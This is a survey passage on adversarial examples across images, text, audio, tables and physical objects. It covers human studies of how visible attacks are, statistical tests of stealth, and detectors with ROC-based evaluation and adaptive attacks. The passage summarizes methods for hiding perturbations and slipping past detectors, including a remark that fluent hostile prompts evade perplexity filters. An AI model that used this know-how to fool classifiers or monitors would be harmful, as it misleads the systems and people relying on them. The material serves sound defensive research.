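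In *Adversarial Attacks Hidden in Plain Sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) hide noise by confining it to visually complex regions. Conversely, a defender can look first at skies, walls and other smooth areas.

### How to test for invisibility

Comparing detection rates can show that one attack is more visible than another, but the usual statistical test can't show that an attack is invisible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for doing so, designed for unrestricted attacks. These have no limit on pixel changes, but the changes are meant to look natural, such as giving a wall a different colour.

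Their definition of a successful unrestricted adversarial example has three parts. Most people must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the model must give it a different one, and people must find altered pictures about as real-looking as originals. The third part allows a stated tolerance $\Delta$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

Here $x$ is an original picture, $x'$ its altered version, $R$ a person's rating of how real a picture looks, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pictures and people. The test compares altered pictures with the collection the originals came from, so a grainy altered picture can pass if the originals are grainy. Participants don't see an altered picture beside its original, so this is a test of what Liu and colleagues call visual benignness. Because the test uses averages, an attack could pass even if a few of its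 pictures looked obviously wrong.

Researchers usually ask whether two averages differ significantly. A significant difference would show that people can tell the pictures apart, but the lack of one proves little, because a small or noisy study can miss a large difference. Suppose a study finds that originals score 0.5 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.1. This difference is not significant, but the true difference could still be a full point.

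Fazlija and colleagues therefore reverse the burden of proof with an equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests. It starts from the assumption that the gap is larger than the tolerance and asks whether the data rule this out. With a tolerance of 0.2, the researchers must reject two hypotheses:

1. Originals score more than 0.2 points higher than altered pictures.
2. Altered pictures score more than 0.2 points higher than originals.

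They can call the two sets of pictures equivalent only if both tests are significant, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The noisy study above would fail. A large study that found a gap of 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, would pass even though the gap is statistically significant. People can detect such a gap on average, but it is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

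The result therefore depends on the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 after repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and calculating how much the average rating of real pictures varied between groups. In the experiment with the widest variation, the average was 0.921 and group averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The tolerance is thus about the size of a chance fluctuation in a group's average, and they did not derive it from what would make a viewer suspicious.

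This is strict, as a rough conversion to $d'$ shows. Ratings of both clean and altered pictures had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a gap of 0.2 points corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.16. An observer who flagged 12.5% of clean pictures would flag about 16% of altered ones.

### Finding participants who pay attention

Liu and colleagues' experience with Mechanical Turk shows why an equivalence test needs careful participants. Random answers would narrow the gap between the two averages and help a visible attack pass.

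Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, another online platform, and paid them about £9 an hour. Before the main task, participants had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly, because many unrestricted attacks change colours. They also had to pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 106 pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real, 50 came from one attack, and six were attention checks, such as a heavily distorted picture or one with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six checks. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained in the analysis.

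The strictness of the screening may not matter much. In one experiment, including seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right moved the average rating of altered pictures from −1.67 to −1.65.

The screening removes noise, but it also limits the study to measuring what alert, motivated people can see. Participants were told in the task description to look for altered pictures, half of the pictures they rated were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded accuracy. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would presumably notice less. Passing this test is therefore good evidence that an attack is hard to see, but a casual viewer may still miss an attack that fails it.

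### Six attacks that failed

The main study had 346 participants and covered six attacks. Three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours selected regions, and Natural Color Fool gives each region colours taken from real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. All six had to fool a classifier trained to resist small $L_\infty$ changes.

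| Attack | Attack success rate | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack came close to passing the equivalence test. Even AdvPP, the best hidden attack, had a gap more than five times the tolerance. The results also indicate that the gap exceeds 0.2 points for every attack, which failing an equivalence test does not establish by itself. The p-values for the hypothesis that originals score more than 0.2 points higher all round to 1.000, so the reverse test, for a gap above 0.2, would be highly significant for every attack.

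A seventh attack also failed, with only 108 successes in 2,966 pictures. It uses several other models to craft pictures that should fool a model the attacker can't access. It was about as hard to see as AdvPP, with a gap of 1.01.

The choice of classifier may have made the attacks more visible than they would be against other models. An attacker has to make larger changes to fool a model that resists small ones, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the colour changes were more obvious than in the original papers' examples. They also suggest that those examples may have been chosen to flatter the attacks. Because the study used a robust classifier, it doesn't show how visible the same methods would be against an undefended model.

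Ratings of real pictures also differed between experiments, even though all six drew them from the same pool. The average was about 1.0 in most experiments, but 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA. Participants in those two experiments also spent longer on each picture. When altered pictures are harder to spot, people doubt the real ones more. An average rating for altered pictures therefore means little without the average for real pictures from the same session.

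Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model doesn't correlate with how well hidden it is. Six attacks are too few to establish this, and the results in the table suggest a possible trade-off between success and stealth. The rank correlation between success and gap is 0.71. The most successful attack was the most visible, and the least successful was the best hidden.

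### Can a program stand in for the participants?

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested a cheaper substitute by giving similar instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, and asking it to rate each picture separately. Rating a set of 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real pictures positively. It rated 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks negatively, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. On average, it rated AdvPP's pictures as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's pictures, people probably will too, so researchers can use it to reject attacks, but they still need human participants to test any attack it doesn't reject.

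Standard image measures did worse. Some of them, such as FID, compare the statistics of the altered collection with those of the real one. A combined score from eight measures, most of them of this type, ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the easiest to spot. This may be partly an artefact of sample size. The team scored only successful adversarial examples, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and about 240 for AdvPP, and Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small collections. In the study, the Fréchet distance was worst for the two attacks with the fewest pictures and best for the one with the most.

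Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures with human ratings picture by picture. The best overall was TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but close to zero for cAdv and AdvPP. For some attacks, the correlation is weak partly because of random variation in the ratings. Participants in the Natural Color Fool experiment gave about 3,000 ratings for more than 1,800 altered pictures, fewer than two per picture, and no measure can closely match averages that noisy. However, AdvPP's pictures had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10.

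### Rating changes that people barely see

Liu, Zhou and colleagues found much better agreement between measures and people's judgments, including the correlation of 0.885 for PSNR given in the previous section. Much of the difference comes from the design of their study, which favored measures of distance. The 60 observers always saw the original next to the altered picture, the attacks changed pixels rather than scenes, and the strength of the attacks ranged from almost nothing to very obvious.

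They built their rating scale because the standard one for image quality has only one grade, "imperceptible", for every change that people can't see. Each observer first looked at a pair of pictures for five seconds. Observers who saw a difference rated how annoying it was, from "perceptible, but not annoying" (60 to 80 points out of 100) down to "very annoying" (0 to 20). Observers who saw none could open a grey map of the difference between the two pictures and brighten it in steps. A change that showed up at 5 times its real strength scored 80, one that needed 20 times scored 95, and one that stayed hidden even then scored 100. No picture in the dataset received the top grade.

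This separates attacks that the standard scale treats as equal, but scores above 80 no longer measure what people see in the picture. A faint change looks the same on the map whether it is in foliage or in a clear sky, although people would notice it sooner in the sky if they were looking at the photograph. These scores mostly reflect the size of the change, which may be another reason why PSNR fits them well.

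PSNR was still unreliable for comparing different types of attack. In one example, a picture with visible noise had a PSNR of 28.35 dB and a human score of 0.33 out of 1. A warped version of the same picture had a lower PSNR of 27.36 dB, which implies a larger change, but people scored it higher, at 0.58. Liu and colleagues' results for noise and whole-picture changes follow the same pattern.

The laboratory conditions were more uniform than in the online studies. All observers used identical monitors at a fixed distance, took breaks after 20 minutes, and worked in groups of 15, with each group rating a quarter of the dataset. But the rule for discarding outliers was unusually strict. The team dropped any score outside the 95% confidence interval of the average for that picture. This interval measures the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of individual scores, and with 15 observers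 it covers only about half a standard deviation on each side. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule discards about 60% of them. The resulting averages may still be fair, but they use far fewer than 15 scores each and leave out much of the disagreement. The team's reported intervals imply that individual scores typically varied by 8 to 18 points around the average, close to a full grade at the upper end.

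### Why attacks with the same budget look different

The four attacks compared in the first section all had a budget of 16, but participants picked out images from some attacks as altered far more often than images from others. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes its own attack, M-Attack-V2, as visually comparable to its predecessor, M-Attack, and better hidden than the others.

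This may be because the attacks used very different shares of the same $L_\infty$ limit, according to measurements in the same paper. The limit of 16 is 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.030 for M-Attack and 0.038 for M-Attack-V2, or 48% and 61% of the limit. For two earlier attacks, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, it was 0.054 and 0.059, or 86% and 94%.

Participants picked pictures from M-Attack-V2 and M-Attack at similar rates, even though M-Attack-V2 alters pictures about a quarter more on average. The arrangement of its noise may make the larger change harder to notice, or ten pictures per attack may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

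Liu and colleagues judge that even a budget of 8 over the whole picture is noticeable. Without seeing the originals, their participants flagged about half of the noise-based evasion attacks and an eighth to a quarter of the clean pictures. Many attack papers nevertheless call budgets of 8 or 16 imperceptible.

### Influence without notice

People may react to a change without being able to point it out. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for a fraction of a second and found that perturbations designed to fool computer models also pushed people towards wrong answers.

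Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph did not show one. People chose the copy that the researchers had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

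A forced choice can reveal a very slight preference, so this doesn't mean that such a change would make anyone mistake a vase for a cat. But "imperceptible" can mean either that people don't become suspicious of a picture or that the change doesn't affect what they think it shows. The observer studies above measure only the first, so an attack could pass all of them and still slightly shift people's judgment of what the picture shows.

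## What counts as unnoticeable in text, sound, tables and physical objects?

An attack on an image can change thousands of pixels, each by an amount too small to see. Text does not allow this, because the smallest possible change is to a single character, which a careful reader can see. Sound allows tiny changes, but people hear some of them much better than others. In a table, each column has its own units and meaning, so a change of 1 can be trivial in one column and absurd in another. On a physical object, the change must be strong enough for a camera to detect from a distance. Pixel distance is therefore of little use in these fields, so researchers use other measures.

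### Text: spelling, meaning and grammar

Any two different sentences can be told apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They list four things that an attack on text may have to preserve: spelling, meaning, grammar, and the impression that nobody has tampered with the text.

*Edit distance* counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It suits attacks that misspell words, but it is a poor measure of what a reader notices. Changing "not" to "now" takes one edit and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing "great" to "superb" takes five edits and mostly preserves it.

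To estimate similarity of meaning, researchers use a model that turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The attacker sets a minimum value, which serves as a perturbation budget.

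Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. TextFooler accepted any replacement with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, a lenient threshold. It turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the standard of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

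Human ratings of how similar two sentences are depend on how the question is worded. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, two judges per task decided whether the original and altered sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so this question favors attacks that swap only a few words.

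A program can check grammar without human judges. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as a plural word after "a" or "an", which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. A reader might dismiss one such error as carelessness, but a defender could search for them automatically.

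### What stricter limits cost the attacker

Morris and colleagues then asked people which word swaps preserve meaning and used the answers to set new limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any change that added a grammar error. The table compares the original TextFooler with the stricter version on short film reviews.

| | Original limits | Stricter limits |
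|---|---|---|
| Rating for preserved meaning (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Judges' accuracy at telling real from altered | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| Attack success rate | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Judges guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so even the stricter version was not perfectly hidden. The attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across all five text datasets tested.

Most of this loss came from the limits on meaning. Dropping the word-level limit while keeping the others raised success on the film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Dropping the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%, so requiring good grammar barely reduces an attacker's success. These figures apply to attacks that swap single words. Morris and colleagues left open how well the same classifiers would withstand attacks that rephrase whole sentences while preserving the meaning.

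The experiments also show that an attack can look better because its limits are looser. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack succeeded more often when both methods had the same limits. Its success rate was 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% with loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones.

### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next. For a text of $N$ words, it is

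$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words.

Suppose a model gives the words of "The film was great" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is $1000^{1/4}\approx5.6$. An attack then replaces "great" with "gargantuan", a swap TextFooler made in another review. If the model gives the new word a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises tenfold, to about 56.

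The same word would be harder to detect by perplexity in a longer text, because the formula averages over all the words. As the last word of a 40-word review, it would raise the perplexity by only about 26%. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the meaning has stayed the same. If the model finds "terrible" as likely as "great", then "The film was terrible" has a perplexity of 5.6 too. Perplexity is less useful for detecting fluent hostile prompts to language models, because they are about as predictable as ordinary text.

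### Do altered sentences read naturally?

The largest of these text studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 people texts of up to 50 words from film and service reviews, some altered by nine word-swapping attacks. It left out misspelling attacks because readers spot these easily and spelling checkers can often undo them. In the main part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and said whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

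Participants called 60.3% of the altered texts computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals. This gives a $d'$ of about 1.05 by the formula from the previous section. Morris and colleagues' judges flagged 57% of TextFooler's reviews and 18.6% of the real ones, which gives 1.07. Both values are close to the 1.2 for people who judged altered images without a reference, although all three are rough estimates from pooled averages.

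The 60.3% is an average over texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues chose so that light and heavy alterations, up to 40% of the words, were about equally common. It therefore does not measure how often readers would notice a typical output of these attacks. Readers were more suspicious of texts with more altered words, so the average overstates how visible an attack is if it usually changes only a few.

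Asking participants whether a review is positive or negative tests whether its meaning survived the attack. They gave the expected answer for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 points of error. For texts altered by two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, hardly better than guessing. Changes in meaning affect the attack success rate as well as stealth, because if an attack turns a favourable review into one that people read as unfavourable, a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

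Participants were more suspicious of altered texts whose meaning was unclear. They flagged 86.8% of those they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. But Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors do not make people suspicious, because participants flagged 44.6% of the altered texts marked "yes" for errors and 73.0% of those marked "no".

This conclusion is doubtful. The questionnaire asked whether each text respects grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors, but the team may have read "yes" as meaning that it does. The results for individual attacks also suggest this mistake. By the team's reading, BERTAttack produced the fewest texts with errors, yet people who could compare the texts with the originals reported added errors more often for BERTAttack than for any other attack. CLARE shows the opposite pattern, and the rank correlation between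 the two measures across all nine attacks is −0.8. If the team did reverse the answers, grammar errors do raise suspicion.

### Sound: hiding noise under louder noise

A recording is a long list of numbers, so an attacker can limit the largest change to any of them, as with pixels. Carlini and Wagner used such a limit in 2018 to make a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence of their choice. Their perturbation is quiet but fairly constant, so listeners can hear it as background noise, especially where the speaker is silent.

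Later attacks use *auditory masking*, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency or in time. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use masking by frequency. They calculate how loud an added sound can be before people hear it:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows, each about an eighth of a second long, and measure how loud each frequency is.
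2. Find the peaks that are loud enough to hear and louder than their close neighbours. These are the maskers.
3. Work out how far each masker raises the limit of hearing at nearby frequencies.
4. Combine these effects with the quietest sound that people can hear in silence. The result is the masking threshold, $\theta_x(k)$, for each frequency $k$.

The attack then pays a penalty wherever the perturbation's loudness, $\bar p_\delta(k)$, exceeds the threshold:

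$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

$K$ is the number of frequencies. If the threshold is 40 decibels at one frequency and 10 at another, a perturbation of 35 decibels incurs no penalty at the first, while one of 15 decibels incurs a penalty of 5 at the second. The louder change would have the larger norm. Because the penalty is not a hard limit, some of the perturbation can remain above the threshold.

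Qin and colleagues played recordings to 80 people recruited online and excluded three who failed simple checks. Each person wore headphones, did one of three tasks and could replay the clips.

| Task | Clean recording | Carlini–Wagner attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Chose the clean clip as more natural than this one | – | 82% | 66% |
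| Called this clip identical to the clean one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Both attacks produced the chosen transcription every time, so masking made the attack much harder to hear without making it less successful. When listeners heard single clips, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, for the reason given in the previous section. When they could compare the attacked clip with the clean one, they preferred the clean one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the terms of the first section, the attack sounds benign but is not quite inaudible to someone who has the original.

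It also failed completely when Qin and colleagues simulated playing the recordings aloud in a room. Their stronger version still used masking and worked about half the time in simulated rooms, but listeners heard noise in 83% of its clips. In that experiment, listeners reported noise in only 6% of clean clips, down from 19%. The team attributes the drop to clean recordings sounding cleaner next to obviously noisy ones.

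Listening tests can also measure what people understand. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners transcribed altered recordings and recognised only the original words, never the hidden command. This is a weaker standard than inaudibility, since someone can hear hiss and still miss the command. It may be enough for an attacker if the listener mistakes the hiss for a bad connection.

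Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, again found that masking made attacks harder for people to hear. This time, however, it also raised the word error rate, so the system's output matched the attacker's chosen text less closely.

### Tables: four measures of an altered record

Most people can tell whether a picture looks odd, but judging a row of medical or financial data takes expertise. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) assumes an expert will check the columns that matter most for the decision. It therefore multiplies the change in each column by the column's importance before computing a norm.

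He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, propose a broader set of measures. Four of them are numerical:

- *Proximity* is the distance between the altered record and the original, usually the $L_2$ norm.
- *Sparsity* is the number or share of columns that changed. Most tables have few columns, so each change counts for more than a changed pixel.
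- *Deviation* is how far the record lies from the general pattern of the data.
- *Sensitivity* adds up the changes after dividing each by its column's standard deviation, $\sum_j|\tilde x_j-x_j|/\sigma_j$. A change of 1 counts for a lot in a column where nearly everyone has the same value.

For deviation they use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between columns into account. In a later version it measures the distance of the altered record $\tilde x$ from the average record $\mu$:

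$$\text{MD}=\sqrt{(\tilde x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\tilde x-\mu)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together. Suppose age and years of work have a correlation of 0.9. Someone one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $2/(1+0.9)\approx1.05$. Someone one standard deviation above average in age and one below in years of work has a squared distance of $2/(1-0.9)=20$. The two are equally far from the average by the $L_2$ norm, but only the second exceeds 5.99, the usual 5% cut-off for an outlier with two columns.

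### A benchmark of attacks on tables

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues) uses these measures to compare five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. FGSM (the method used in the panda example), BIM and PGD limit the largest change to any column, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for a small $L_2$ change. The table gives the range across the four models for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending.

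| Attack | Attack success rate | Average $L_2$ distance | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | 77–100% | 0.58–1.68 | 99–100% |
| DeepFool | 99–100% | 0.13–0.27 | 24–51% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 35–51% | 0.00–0.07 | 6–9% |
| Random noise | 34–48% | 0.72 | 77–79% |

DeepFool had the best combination of success and small changes, both on this dataset and across the whole benchmark. Carlini–Wagner looks even better hidden, but it had little effect on this dataset. The success rate appears to include records the model already got wrong, and on COMPAS the models got 29% to 33% wrong without any attack.

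On another dataset, jm1, Carlini–Wagner moved the records by an average distance that rounds to zero when it attacked logistic regression, the simplest of the four models. Its success rate was still 19.25%, exactly the model's ordinary error rate, and the test still flagged 15.5% of the records as outliers. That 15.5% is in effect the test's false positive rate on untouched data, so the outlier rates of other attacks on jm1 should be compared with it.

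The benchmark also combines the four measures into one score using a harmonic mean, where lower means better hidden. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value, so an attack with the worst possible value of 1 on three measures and 0.01 on the fourth would score 0.04, which looks excellent. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the combined score.

### When columns contradict each other

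A record can have plausible values in every column and still be impossible. COMPAS has one column for a person's age and another for their age group. In one of He and colleagues' examples, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group at "Greater than 45". An auditor can find every such record without statistics, using a one-line rule that compares the two columns. In a second example, DeepFool changed both columns consistently, but He and colleagues attribute this to chance because nothing in its method links them.

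Both records have other problems. DeepFool raised the number of previous offences from 0 to 38, which is implausible for an 18-year-old, and changed the person's recorded race. He et al. therefore add three checks that need knowledge of the subject: whether the attack changed anything that should stay fixed, whether each value is realistic, and whether related columns agree.

Weighting columns by importance doesn't guarantee realistic values either. When He and colleagues ran the attack from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* on diabetes records, it raised one woman's body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1. Neither of their studies showed altered records to doctors, loan officers or other experts, so the measures still rely on assumptions about what they would notice.

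### Physical objects: does it look ordinary in its place?

A physical attack, such as a printed patch or a patterned shirt, has to keep working at different distances and angles, in different light and through different cameras. Zhang and colleagues call this physical robustness. It requires strong changes, and Qin and colleagues, citing earlier work on printed photographs, put the distortion at more than 16 times what a digital attack needs.

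People will therefore see the pattern, so the attack's stealth depends on whether they find it suspicious. Whether a pattern looks harmless, called its visual benignness, depends on its surroundings. A sticker on a lamp post is unremarkable, but the same sticker in the middle of a stop sign may prompt someone to remove it. Visual benignness can't be judged from pictures of the patch alone or measured by its distance from a blank surface.

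Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, collected human ratings of how natural physical attacks look in driving scenes and recorded where people looked. The ratings depended on both the pattern and the environment, and were related to people's gaze. Earlier studies each judged naturalness differently, so their results are hard to compare.

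A fair test would mix attacked objects with ordinary stickers, graffiti and printed shirts in similar scenes. It would also use realistic viewing times, since a driver has a second or two to look at a sign and a maintenance worker has several minutes.

### What the four cases share

In all four fields, an attack has to pass for an ordinary example of its kind to go unnoticed, and its closeness to the original only partly predicts whether it will. As with images, a test of stealth also needs unaltered examples for comparison, because readers, listeners and outlier tests flag some of those too.

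The alteration also has to leave the correct answer unchanged, so that the model's new answer is a mistake. If a review now reads as negative, or a record now describes a different person, the new answer may be correct. Distance limits on images mostly prevent this, because a small enough change leaves a cat looking like a cat. But changing one word in a sentence or one value in a table can change the correct answer, so researchers have to check separately that it hasn't.

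## Can a detector catch what a person misses?

A detector can catch many changes that are invisible to people, because it can compare exact pixel values, read a model's internal numbers and keep a record of everything a user has sent. But an attacker who knows how the detector works can usually find a change that gets past it, so a high detection rate means little until someone has tested the detector against such an attacker.

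### Four kinds of detector

Some detectors are classifiers trained on clean and attacked inputs. They estimate how likely it is that someone altered an input, using either the input itself or measurements computed from it, and flag the input when the estimate passes a threshold. The measurements may come from frequency analysis, which separates gradual changes in brightness from rapid ones. This is useful because adversarial noise often adds rapid changes. Measurements may also come from *steganalysis*, the detection of messages hidden in image files. A steganalysis program predicts each pixel from its neighbours and records the errors. Even faint noise disturbs the regular patterns that these errors follow in an untouched photograph.

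Other detectors measure how far an input lies from clean data inside the model. They run the input through the model and record the list of numbers $h(x)$ that one of its late layers produces. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compare this list with those of clean training images by the Mahalanobis distance, which the previous section applied to table rows. In squared form, it is

$$M(x)=\min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

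Here $\mu_c$ is the average list for clean images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is again the covariance matrix. The minimum picks out the nearest class. The detector raises an alarm when $M(x)$ is larger than for, say, 95% of clean images.

A detector can also check whether a small, harmless change to the input alters the model's answer. It smooths or compresses the input, runs the model on both versions and compares the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model gives a clean photograph 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and a smoothed copy 85% and 15%. The differences add up to 0.1. An adversarial version of the photograph might get 10% and 90% before smoothing but 70% and 30% after it. Those differences add up to 1.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate the adversarial version from the clean one. A related method leaves the input unchanged, randomly switches off parts of the network (dropout)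 and checks how much the answers vary.

Finally, a service can monitor each user's query history, which can reveal an attack even when each query looks ordinary on its own. An attacker who can't inspect a model often has to send it hundreds or thousands of trial inputs. The monitor counts how many of a user's queries are near-copies of earlier ones, or how many the model classified as forbidden content, and raises an alarm when the count passes a limit.

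### Invisible to people, obvious to a program

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used two detectors to compare attacks on a classifier of ImageNet photographs. One was SRM, a steganalysis method, and the other was a neural network trained to separate altered pictures from clean ones. Each picture had 89,401 pixels.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change (0–255) | SRM detection rate | Trained network's accuracy |
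|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 80,372 | 1 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| I-FGSM | 87,870 | 4 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| SparseFool | 81 | 255 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GreedyFool | 27 | 255 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| GreedyFool | 222.5 | 10 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| GreedyFool | 1,121 | 2.5 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

I-FGSM applies the method from the panda example repeatedly in small steps. In the first row, it changed each colour value by at most one unit. People could hardly see such a change, but SRM detected it 99.4% of the time. Dong and colleagues say SparseFool's 81 strongly altered pixels are obvious to a person, yet SRM detected them less often. SRM is built to find faint changes spread over many pixels, so the attacks it detects more easily are roughly the ones people find harder to see. The trained network detected both kinds.

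GreedyFool, the team's own attack, changes few pixels and places the changes where another network predicts they will be hard to notice. With a limit of 10, this placement lowered the trained network's accuracy from 75.4% to 67.9%, although the attack had to change more pixels (a median of 222.5 instead of 161). With a limit of 2.5, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. That result shows only that this network failed to detect a difference. The next section covers the statistical question of whether any detector could.

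The SRM figures are harder to interpret because the comparison lists no false positive rates.

### ROC curves and the cost of false alarms

Most detectors give each input a score and flag the inputs that score above a threshold, as the model behind $d'$ assumes human observers do. The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

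The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarizes the plot in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means attacked inputs tend to score lower than clean ones.

Two detectors can have the same AUC and perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A's ROC curve rises in a straight line from zero to 60% of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%, then in another straight line to 100% caught at a false positive rate of 100%. Detector B's curve rises in a straight line from zero and reaches 100% of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 41%. Both have an AUC of 0.795. If a service receives a million clean inputs and 1,000 attacked ones, and sets each detector to a false positive rate of 1%, each will flag about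 10,000 clean inputs, but A will catch about 600 attacks and B about 24.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | 600 | 24 |
| False alarms, out of 1,000,000 clean inputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 5.7% | 0.2% |

If an analyst spends one minute on each alarm, the false alarms alone take about 167 hours. Detector B needs a 25% false positive rate to catch about as many attacks as A, which would produce 250,000 false alarms. The AUC hides this difference because it weights all false positive rates equally, including those too high for practical use.

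*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) therefore recommends reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high for a large service. If one input in a thousand were an attack, which is a high rate, Detector A would raise 94 false alarms for every 6 attacks it detected.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

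An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the detector it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the defender must specify the defence completely before the attacker designs the attack. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the test has to start again.

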